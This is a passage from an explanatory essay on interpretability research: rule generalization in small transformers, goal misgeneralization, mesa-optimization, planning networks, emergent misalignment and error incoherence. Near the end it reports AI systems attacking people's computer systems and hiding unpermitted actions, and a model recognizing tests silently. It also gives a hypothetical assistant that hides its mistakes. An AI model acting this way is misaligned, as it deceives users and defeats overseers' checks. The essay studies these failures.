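Over all comparisons, the exact margin predicts preferences almost as well as the two cues, because they usually favor the same answer. The near ties separate them, but the 2.2% exaggerates the difference. Because Sasaki and colleagues fitted each formula to all the comparisons, including some with very large margins, a formula that multiplies the margin by a constant predicts almost no preference when the margin is close to zero. Even a model that converted units perfectly and strongly preferred the right answer could score near zero on this test.

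The 76.3% figure is better evidence. When quantities in different units are nearly equal, the larger number always goes with the smaller unit, so knowing which quantity has the larger number is almost no help in telling which quantity is larger. If Qwen converted units exactly, its preferences should not have followed the cues in these cases, but they did. Near ties between quantities in the same unit are less informative, because comparing the numbers is then the correct method.

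This method needs the probabilities of both answers, which not every company provides for its models. Sasaki and colleagues also had the model's weights, so they could use a form of activation patching to check that the cues affected the answers. Patching the parts of the activations that represented the two cues changed the model's choice as predicted more often than patching the parts that represented the two quantities on a common scale.

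The tests covered only models that answer immediately. A model that reasons at length can write "1.2 m = 120 cm" before it answers, and then it only has to compare the numbers.

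## Balanced parentheses: predicting behavior on unseen inputs

An experimenter who knows which inputs distinguish two methods, such as 130 cm and 1.2 m, can test the network on those inputs. Often nobody knows in advance which inputs matter, so it would be more useful to examine a network on familiar inputs and predict what it will do on *out-of-distribution* ones, which differ in kind from its training data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works on a task where two rules fit the training data equally well.

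### Two rules that fit the same examples

The networks read a string of up to 40 parentheses and answer true or false. The *equal-count* rule labels a string true if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The *nesting* rule also requires that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones as the string is read from left to right. The string "(())" satisfies both rules and "()))" satisfies neither. The training data contained only strings on which the rules agree. The rules disagree on strings such as "())(", which satisfies the equal-count rule because it has two parentheses of each kind, but breaks the nesting rule because its first three symbols include two closing parentheses and only one opening one.

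Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers with one to three layers, varying the number of attention heads, the weight decay, the initial weights and the order of the training data. All reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings similar to the training data. They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not properly nested. One cluster of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, while another rejected most of them.

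Li and colleagues take this as evidence that networks follow one rule or another, not a blend, but many networks fell between the two clusters. By the end of training, only 53% of the networks rejected either at most 20% of the new strings or at least 80%. Sixty-six networks accepted every new string, while only three rejected every one. The three-layer networks varied the most.

### A heuristic that shows only on unfamiliar strings

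A third cluster of 18 networks accepted new strings that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest. On strings like those in training, this heuristic would be right only about 75% of the time, because it accepts all the true strings, which make up half of the data, but also about half of the false ones. Since these networks scored at least 99%, they must have been using more than this heuristic on familiar strings.

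Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic is left over from an early stage of training, and that the networks later learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. All 18 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a technique that tends to remove parts a network no longer needs. Many other one-layer networks trained without weight decay seem to have judged strings by their first symbol before they learned to check for equal counts.

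The results don't require any suppression, however. Suppose a network accepts a string only if the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening parenthesis. Every true training string passes both checks, and every false one fails the count. The new strings all have equal counts, so the first symbol alone decides. About 45% of them begin with an opening parenthesis, which gives these results:

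| Checks in the network | Training-type strings classified correctly | New strings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 45% |
| Count only | 100% | 100% |
| First symbol only | 75% | 45% |

Removing the first-symbol check does not reduce accuracy on familiar strings, so its share by that measure is 0%, but the check determines every answer on the new strings. The count check is essential on familiar strings and makes no difference on the new ones. Under either explanation, an experimenter who measured shares using only strings like those in training could dismiss the part of the network that matters most on other strings.

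### What decides between the rules

No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, and all 60 trained with weight decay learned the equal-count rule. Two-layer networks usually leaned toward nesting, while some three-layer networks leaned toward nesting and others toward equal counts. Weight decay pushed one- and three-layer networks toward equal counts but two-layer networks toward nesting. If weight decay favors the more efficient circuit here, as it does in modular addition, which rule is more efficient depends on the network's design.

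Changing only the random starting weights or the random order of the training data also changed the share of new strings that a network rejected, in the most extreme cases by more than 90 percentage points. The number of attention heads had no significant effect.

The choice of ordinary training examples matters too, even when both rules label them all correctly. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained 100 three-layer networks on the original data and 100 on a mixture with added strings such as "(())))", which both rules reject because it has two extra closing parentheses at the end. Networks trained on the original data rejected an average of 31.0% of the strings that separate the rules. Those trained on the mixture rejected 0.4%, and all of them had learned to compare counts. Adding strings whose total counts are almost equal, but in which the running count of closing parentheses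 is higher for most of the string, raised the average to 49.7%.

Wang and Murfet chose these strings using a measure of how precisely a network's weights must be set to keep its loss low. Their theory predicts that, between two rules with the same loss, training favors the one that needs less precision. The first set of strings made nesting need more precision, as intended. The second set was meant to make the equal-count rule need more precision, but it reduced the precision needed for both rules, especially nesting. Training still shifted toward nesting, as they intended, but not because the equal-count rule needed more precision.

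### Reading the rule from attention

Li and colleagues next tried to predict each network's rule from its attention on ordinary strings. The networks give their answer at a marker after the last parenthesis, so the researchers examined which symbols each head attends to from there. They call a symbol a *violation* if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones by that point. In "()))", the number of opening minus closing parentheses is 1, 0, −1, −2 after each symbol, so the last two symbols are violations.

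Some heads give every violation more attention than any other symbol, or give every violation less. Li and colleagues call a head *hierarchical* if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other symbols. A network can check for equal counts without locating the violations, so one with a hierarchical head seems more likely to use the nesting rule.

This guess was usually right. Among the two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. The absence of such a head is less informative, because 32% of the networks that rejected more than half didn't have one.

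The researchers also tested the predictor on networks they had not used to fit it. They report the *AUROC*, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen network from the nesting cluster gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Information used | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
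| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings here are the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay. Knowing these settings is more useful than examining a network's internals for anyone who has already tested networks trained with the same settings. Examining the internals helps when the combination of depth and weight decay is new.

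The attention statistics include the largest attention weight and how much attention goes to the end of the string. They are not based on nesting, yet they predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. The advantage of the heads is that a researcher can see why they should predict nesting, whereas the statistics have to be calibrated on networks whose rule is already known.

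### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test with 79 six-layer transformers that turn English statements into questions. In training, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

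This time the relevant heads were those that put more than 20% of their attention on the main auxiliary just before the question begins. On held-out networks, the presence of these heads predicted whether a network followed the main-clause rule with an AUROC of 0.76. All 79 networks had the same training settings, so differences in settings can't explain this result.

The prediction is still modest. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% mostly used the main-clause rule on new statements. The published figures imply that the share was about 67% across all the networks and about 40% among those without the head.

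### Heads that oppose the rule they predict

A head can be a sign of a rule without helping to carry it out. Most of the hierarchical heads in the parentheses networks were what Li and colleagues call *sign-matching* heads. On ordinary strings, such a head attends to violations if the string has more closing parentheses than opening ones, and to the other symbols if it doesn't. The new strings all have equal numbers of each, so these heads should attend to the other symbols. A quarter of them consistently attended to violations instead, so the description that was accurate on ordinary strings was wrong about those heads on the new ones.

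To see what the heads contribute, the researchers ablated their attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. Networks whose heads favored violations on the new strings then rejected fewer of those strings, so the attention had supported the nesting rule. Networks whose heads were still sign-matching on the new strings rejected more of them, so those heads had hindered the rule, even though networks with such heads are more likely to follow it. Ablating one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

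Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Weight decay makes these heads more common, so they are probably not leftovers like the first-symbol heuristic.

The opposing effect appears only when the heads are sorted by what they do on the new strings. A real prediction has to sort them by what they do on ordinary strings, and with that sorting, ablating either type of head tended to weaken nesting. So someone with only ordinary strings could predict the rule but could not tell which heads would oppose it. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads changed behavior on new statements by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues therefore claim only that the reversal can happen.

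On ordinary parentheses strings, flattening all the attention patterns lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, even where it had a large effect on the new strings. Across networks, the effects on ordinary and new strings had a correlation of just 0.24. The correlation may be weak partly because accuracy on ordinary strings varied so little. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits make up for the lost attention on familiar strings and become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

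The measured share of behavior that comes from each mechanism therefore depends on both the network and the set of inputs. For example, the neurons in Llama3-8B's arithmetic circuit could matter much less, or have a different effect, on longer numbers.

### When causes predict better than correlations

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) give a more favorable account of causal features in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether each answer from a language model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was correct in five tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, judging whether a price lies within a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following an instruction.

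For each task, they first wrote down the intermediate results that a correct method would need, such as whether the price is above the lower limit in the price task. They then searched for the part of the model's activations that carries each result by swapping parts between familiar prompts until the answers changed as they would if the model used that method.

Their best predictor, *counterfactual simulation*, reuses those swaps. It copies the relevant part of a new prompt's activations into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the model's answers to the familiar prompts change as expected, it has probably computed the intermediate result correctly, and the method predicts that its answer to the new prompt is right.

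Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognize correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. The AUROC here is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. The table shows the best of several versions of the confidence score.

| Task and prompts | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
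|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, familiar format | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Prices, different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, different language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Instruction, longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The probe was the best predictor on familiar price questions but little better than guessing when the currency changed. It had evidently learned a feature that correlated with correct answers only in the familiar format. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

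Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model actually uses can reliably predict what it will do. The heads in the question task are a counterexample, since they predicted which rule a network had learned even though ablating them had little effect. But the two sets of results are mostly compatible. Li and colleagues compare many networks and ask which rule each one learned, and a side effect of learning a rule can reveal that. Huang and colleagues study one model and ask which of its answers are right, and a feature that merely accompanies correct answers can easily mislead in that case.

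The unfamiliar inputs also differ. Writing a price in another currency leaves the correct method unchanged, so we can check whether the model still uses it. The new parentheses strings distinguish between two methods that were equally correct on the training data. A causal experiment on ordinary strings could confirm that a network computes whether a string is valid and still not show which definition of "valid" it uses.

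Huang and colleagues also found that some features in early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was correct, probably because the model computes them properly even when it goes wrong later. Their method requires a researcher to propose the intermediate results. For multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the only structure they could use was the question format, and the method predicted correctness only slightly better than the model's confidence did.

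### Tests on code and harder problems

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tried the approach on two models that judge whether their own programs are correct. To predict which judgments were right, they trained predictors on one programming language and tested them on another. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe limited to the causal part of the activations had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary probe and 0.64 for confidence. For gpt-oss-20b, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative. No method reliably predicted which judgments were right when the type of programming task changed.

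In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, swapping the causal part between programs produced the intended judgment more than 90% of the time. But after a change of language, the causal part predicted whether a judgment was correct no better than a random part of the same size.

Similarly, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that some directions in a model's activations predict whether statements are true across many subjects, but directions specific to one subject are better for controlling what the model says. A general direction may be a sum of the specific ones, which would make it useful for detection even if the model doesn't use the sum itself.

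Examining a language model's internals has not yet predicted its everyday behavior better than reading its text. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's response. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that saw only the transcript.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) will provide another test, using competition mathematics. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes. In early trials on one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe of its activations was right 58% of the time and a method based on its confidence while reasoning was right 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

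## From rules to goals: what the mix would say about alignment

The parentheses networks learned from examples on which two rules always agreed. A network that takes actions can likewise learn one of two goals that lead to the same behavior throughout training, and nobody may notice which one it learned until the situation changes. Getting it to learn the intended goal is part of *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend.

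Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels by *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens the actions that lead to reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

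The agent could not have completed so many levels by memorizing a few sequences of moves, so its skill at getting through them was fairly general, but its goal was not. "Move right" is a heuristic for finding the coin, and it works only when the coin is at the right. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one the reward was meant to encourage. An agent that dies or gets stuck shows a failure of capability instead.

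A little variety in training made a large difference in the coin game, but the amount needed evidently depends on the task. When the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000), the agent missed the coin much less often in the test, and more randomization helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level later collected coins anywhere. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the corner unless the cheese had been spread over quite a large region in training.

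### One agent, more than one goal

Even the CoinRun agent that never saw a misplaced coin in training was a mixture. It missed the coin less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so the coin somewhat influenced its behavior.

The agent also had two parts with different goals. Its *actor* chooses actions, and its *critic* estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. To test whether the agent had learned to move right or to move to the wall, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the end wall. It ran straight through all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have predicted the wrong behavior.

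Langosco and colleagues also propose a test for whether a failing agent is still pursuing something. It compares two explanations of the agent's path. In one, an agent is heading for some goal. In the other, a simple device reacts to whatever is directly in front of it. The better explanation gives the path a higher probability, and so a lower value of −log(probability). They tried this on paths that they generated on a 20 × 20 grid:

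| Path | Agent explanation | Device explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 |
| Wanders until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 |

Only the first path counts as goal-directed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments, and it requires a list of possible goals.

### When training should produce search

The test classifies behavior, and an agent can move toward a goal without representing it internally. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, therefore define an *optimizer* as a system that searches possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. A trained network that does search is a *mesa-optimizer*,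 and its objective can differ from the one its developers trained it on.

They expected many networks of the time to be collections of finely tuned heuristics, and asked when training would produce search instead. Their model counts *optimization power* in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning separate rules for N kinds of situation, or on building a search procedure that supplies x bits in whatever situation comes up. If building the procedure costs f(x), the total available in each situation is

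(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². The best choice of x is then N/2, as long as the budget allows it:

| Kinds of situation | Bits from tuned rules | Bits from search | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.5 | 5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 30 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

Tuned rules account for nearly all of the behavior when there are 10 kinds of situation, and search does when there are 60. The exact numbers depend on the invented penalty, but greater variety favors search because training spreads its tuning over more situations.

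The formula's weak point is its assumption that every kind of situation needs a completely different policy. Llama's neurons for last digits help with thousands of different sums, so training doesn't have to tune new ones for each sum. Where rules overlap like this, a bag of heuristics can stay competitive in a much more varied environment than the formula suggests.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue from description length. A list of every turn in one long maze can be longer than a program that finds a path through any maze, so training that favors short programs might produce general search even if it includes only one maze.

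Other pressures favor heuristics. Search takes many steps, so a limit on computation favors rules worked out in advance. Most training methods also proceed by small improvements, and half of a search procedure may be useless. But a network that can store intermediate results is better able to search, and a language model can store them by writing out long reasoning. These arguments don't establish which pressure is stronger in a particular network, so researchers have looked for search inside trained networks.

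### Plans in a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. One careless push can make a level unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in simulator to try moves in. The network has three layers and runs them three times before each move.

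They trained two kinds of probe on the numbers the network stores for each square. One predicts whether the player will step onto the square later, and from which direction, and the other predicts whether a box will leave the square, and in which direction. Both did far better than similar probes of the raw board, so the network had already computed much of this information. Together, the predictions form routes that usually connect boxes to targets.

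In Bush and colleagues' examples, these routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. The network sometimes starts on a short route and replaces it with a longer one when the short one is blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still searching.

To find out whether the network acts on these routes, they designed levels with a short solution and a similar but longer one. They then changed the activations so that the probes read "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network solved the level the long way, compared with changes of similar size in random directions:

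| Layer changed | Player's route (random) | Box's route (random) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

A network that only followed a signpost on each square might also respond to such changes, especially since the researchers repeated the "never" signal at every step. Better evidence of planning is that the routes grew over time and that, in some examples, the network formed a new route after the change. During training, the routes also became readable at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra time to compute.

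This is good evidence that training can produce something like search without anyone building it in. It doesn't show what share of the network's moves depend on planning. The ability to plan also doesn't guarantee that a network will pursue a particular goal, since the same network carried out the worse plan after the researchers changed a few activations.

### Look-ahead that loses to habit

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) looked for planning in the network that proposes moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They used puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves. With activation patching, they found that activations at the squares where later moves of the solution would land had unusually large effects on the network's choice of next move. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess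 neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this varies greatly with the position.

Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that favor look-ahead. They say that its role in ordinary positions depends on how the network combines it with simple heuristics, but they did not determine how it does this. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which the network finds a correct solution partway through its computation and then loses it. The paper concludes that look-ahead still operates in these puzzles, but that learned preferences for other moves override it. This resembles the addition network that computed a true digit and then replaced it with a memorized one.

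These puzzles support the reply to Hubinger and colleagues that heuristics may persist even in a network that has learned to search. They also limit what we can conclude from finding a planner, because its plan may not determine the move.

### Bad advice that spreads

In CoinRun, the agent learned a poor substitute for the intended goal. Language models can also learn a much broader lesson than their training examples require. Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

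*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to incorrect answers in eight other areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Training on incorrect answers in any one area made the model broadly misaligned, more so than training on insecure code. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

A model trained on bad health advice could learn to give bad advice only about health, or to give harmful answers in general. Both solutions fit the training data, but the narrow one needs the bad behavior and a condition that limits it to health. If that condition takes extra weight, the broad solution is more efficient, and the theory that explains grokking would predict that training favors the broad solution.

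*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers indirect support. The researchers trained a model on one narrow dataset with various learning schedules, looking for a solution that fit the data equally well but made the model behave better elsewhere. They found no strong example. Such a solution may still exist, since they tried only some ways of reaching it. Their search also didn't measure how efficient either solution is.

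The broad solution may also be easy to learn because the model already contains most of it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the neurons of further-trained models, including some with emergent misalignment, with those of the original models, and found that further training reuses functions the neurons had already acquired. Similarly, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* used a model's activations on particular questions before the narrow training to partly predict how badly it would answer them afterward.

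*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* finds that the bad behavior, though broad, spreads more readily to prompts that share an underlying structure with the training examples, and to prompts that leave more room for a coherent harmful answer. This unevenness is hard to explain by a single harmful goal that the model applies to every question. It seems more likely that training strengthened a set of existing tendencies together.

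### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a model pursues a wrong goal, its errors should tend in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to ask whether advanced AI will fail by pursuing the wrong goals or by acting incoherently. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

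Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The paper's main measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance as a share of total error. It is 0% if the model always makes the same mistake and 100% if its errors cancel out on average.

For programming tasks, they score each test as 1 if the model's program passes and 0 if it fails. The calculation for a single test is simple:

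| Share of attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. On every kind of task, errors were less consistent where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty explains part of this, because harder questions take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, errors were less consistent in the longer ones, while accuracy differed little. Telling the models to reason more had a much smaller effect, and usually made errors more consistent.

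Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

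Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a misaligned goal. The evidence for this prediction is weaker than the evidence for the trend with length.

One reason is that incoherence can rise because a model is improving. In the example above, the model that passes 60% of the time is better than the one that passes 10% of the time, but its errors are also six times as incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models improved fastest on the hardest questions, so some of the rise in incoherence there may reflect a change from nearly always wrong to sometimes right. Improvement can't easily explain the trend with length, since accuracy was lower on the questions that took longer.

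Varied actions can also serve a constant goal. The CoinRun agent jumps at different moments in different levels but always runs to the right. Bias has no clear definition without a right answer, so on open-ended safety questions Hägele and colleagues measured how much the answers varied in meaning. But answers with different meanings could still serve the same goal.

Hägele and colleagues also note a limit of their tasks, in which the training objective and the intended one were essentially the same. They expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve, because the other errors shrink. So their results are most relevant where developers have specified the right goal. Even then, the split reveals little about a wrong goal that produces no errors on the test. On ordinary CoinRun levels, for example, an agent that pursues the coin and one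 that only moves right both succeed.

The split between bias and variance also doesn't separate heuristics from algorithms. A heuristic that classifies every string by its first symbol makes the same mistakes each time, so all of its error is bias. If a model uses the right algorithm for a cipher but makes random slips, its error is mostly variance.

### Two ways for good behavior to fail

Suppose an AI programming assistant reliably reports its own mistakes during training. It might do so through any of three mechanisms:

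| Mechanism | When a mistake triggers no warning |
|---|---|
| Heuristic: report a mistake if there is an error message | Probably says nothing |
| General procedure, intended aim: keep the user informed | Reports it |
| General procedure, wrong aim: keep the user satisfied | Hides it if the user is unlikely to find out |

If every mistake in training produced an error message and users were always annoyed to discover an unreported one, all three would look the same. The heuristic fails when its cue is missing. The wrong aim fails more systematically, because an assistant with that aim can work out new ways to hide mistakes in situations its training never covered.

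If good behavior comes from a general procedure, that is therefore reassuring only if we also know the procedure's goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that competently pursues a wrong goal is more dangerous than an incapable one, because it can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while the incapable agent only causes accidents. That seems right for a very capable system, though an incapable system can also cause serious accidents if it controls something important.

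CoinRun also shows why one percentage for the whole network would not be enough. The agent had a fairly general skill and a heuristic goal, and an average of the two would hide the combination that caused the failure. Researchers would have to measure the mix separately for a system's abilities and for its goals.

### What researchers have measured in deployed models

None of the work described here has done this for the models that companies offer to the public. The existing evidence is mostly about particular incidents and internal states.

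Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by its Claude models during evaluations and internal use. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Such reports show that good behavior sometimes lapses, but on their own they aren't enough to tell whether the cause is a missing heuristic or a wrong aim.

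Evidence from inside the models is more specific. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A better reconstruction means the description contains more information about the activation, but this training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it. The researchers checked their findings with other methods.

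This matters because "behave well" and "behave well when this looks like a test" lead to the same behavior on every test that the model recognizes, just as "get the coin" and "move right" did on every training level. The audit shows that good test results are weaker evidence when the model can recognize the tests, though it doesn't show that Claude behaved well only when a situation looked like a test.

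Until recently, the long-term plan of Anthropic's interpretability team was to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misalignment that they don't express and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. One reason for the urgency is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

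Cammarata is more optimistic about complete explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that earlier networks looked tangled mainly because of fixable problems in their design and in the tools used to study them. If he is right, one obstacle to measuring the mix is smaller than many researchers believed. But researchers labeled most of Llama3-8B's important arithmetic neurons without settling how those neurons work together to add, and a model's goal may be harder to identify than its method for adding.
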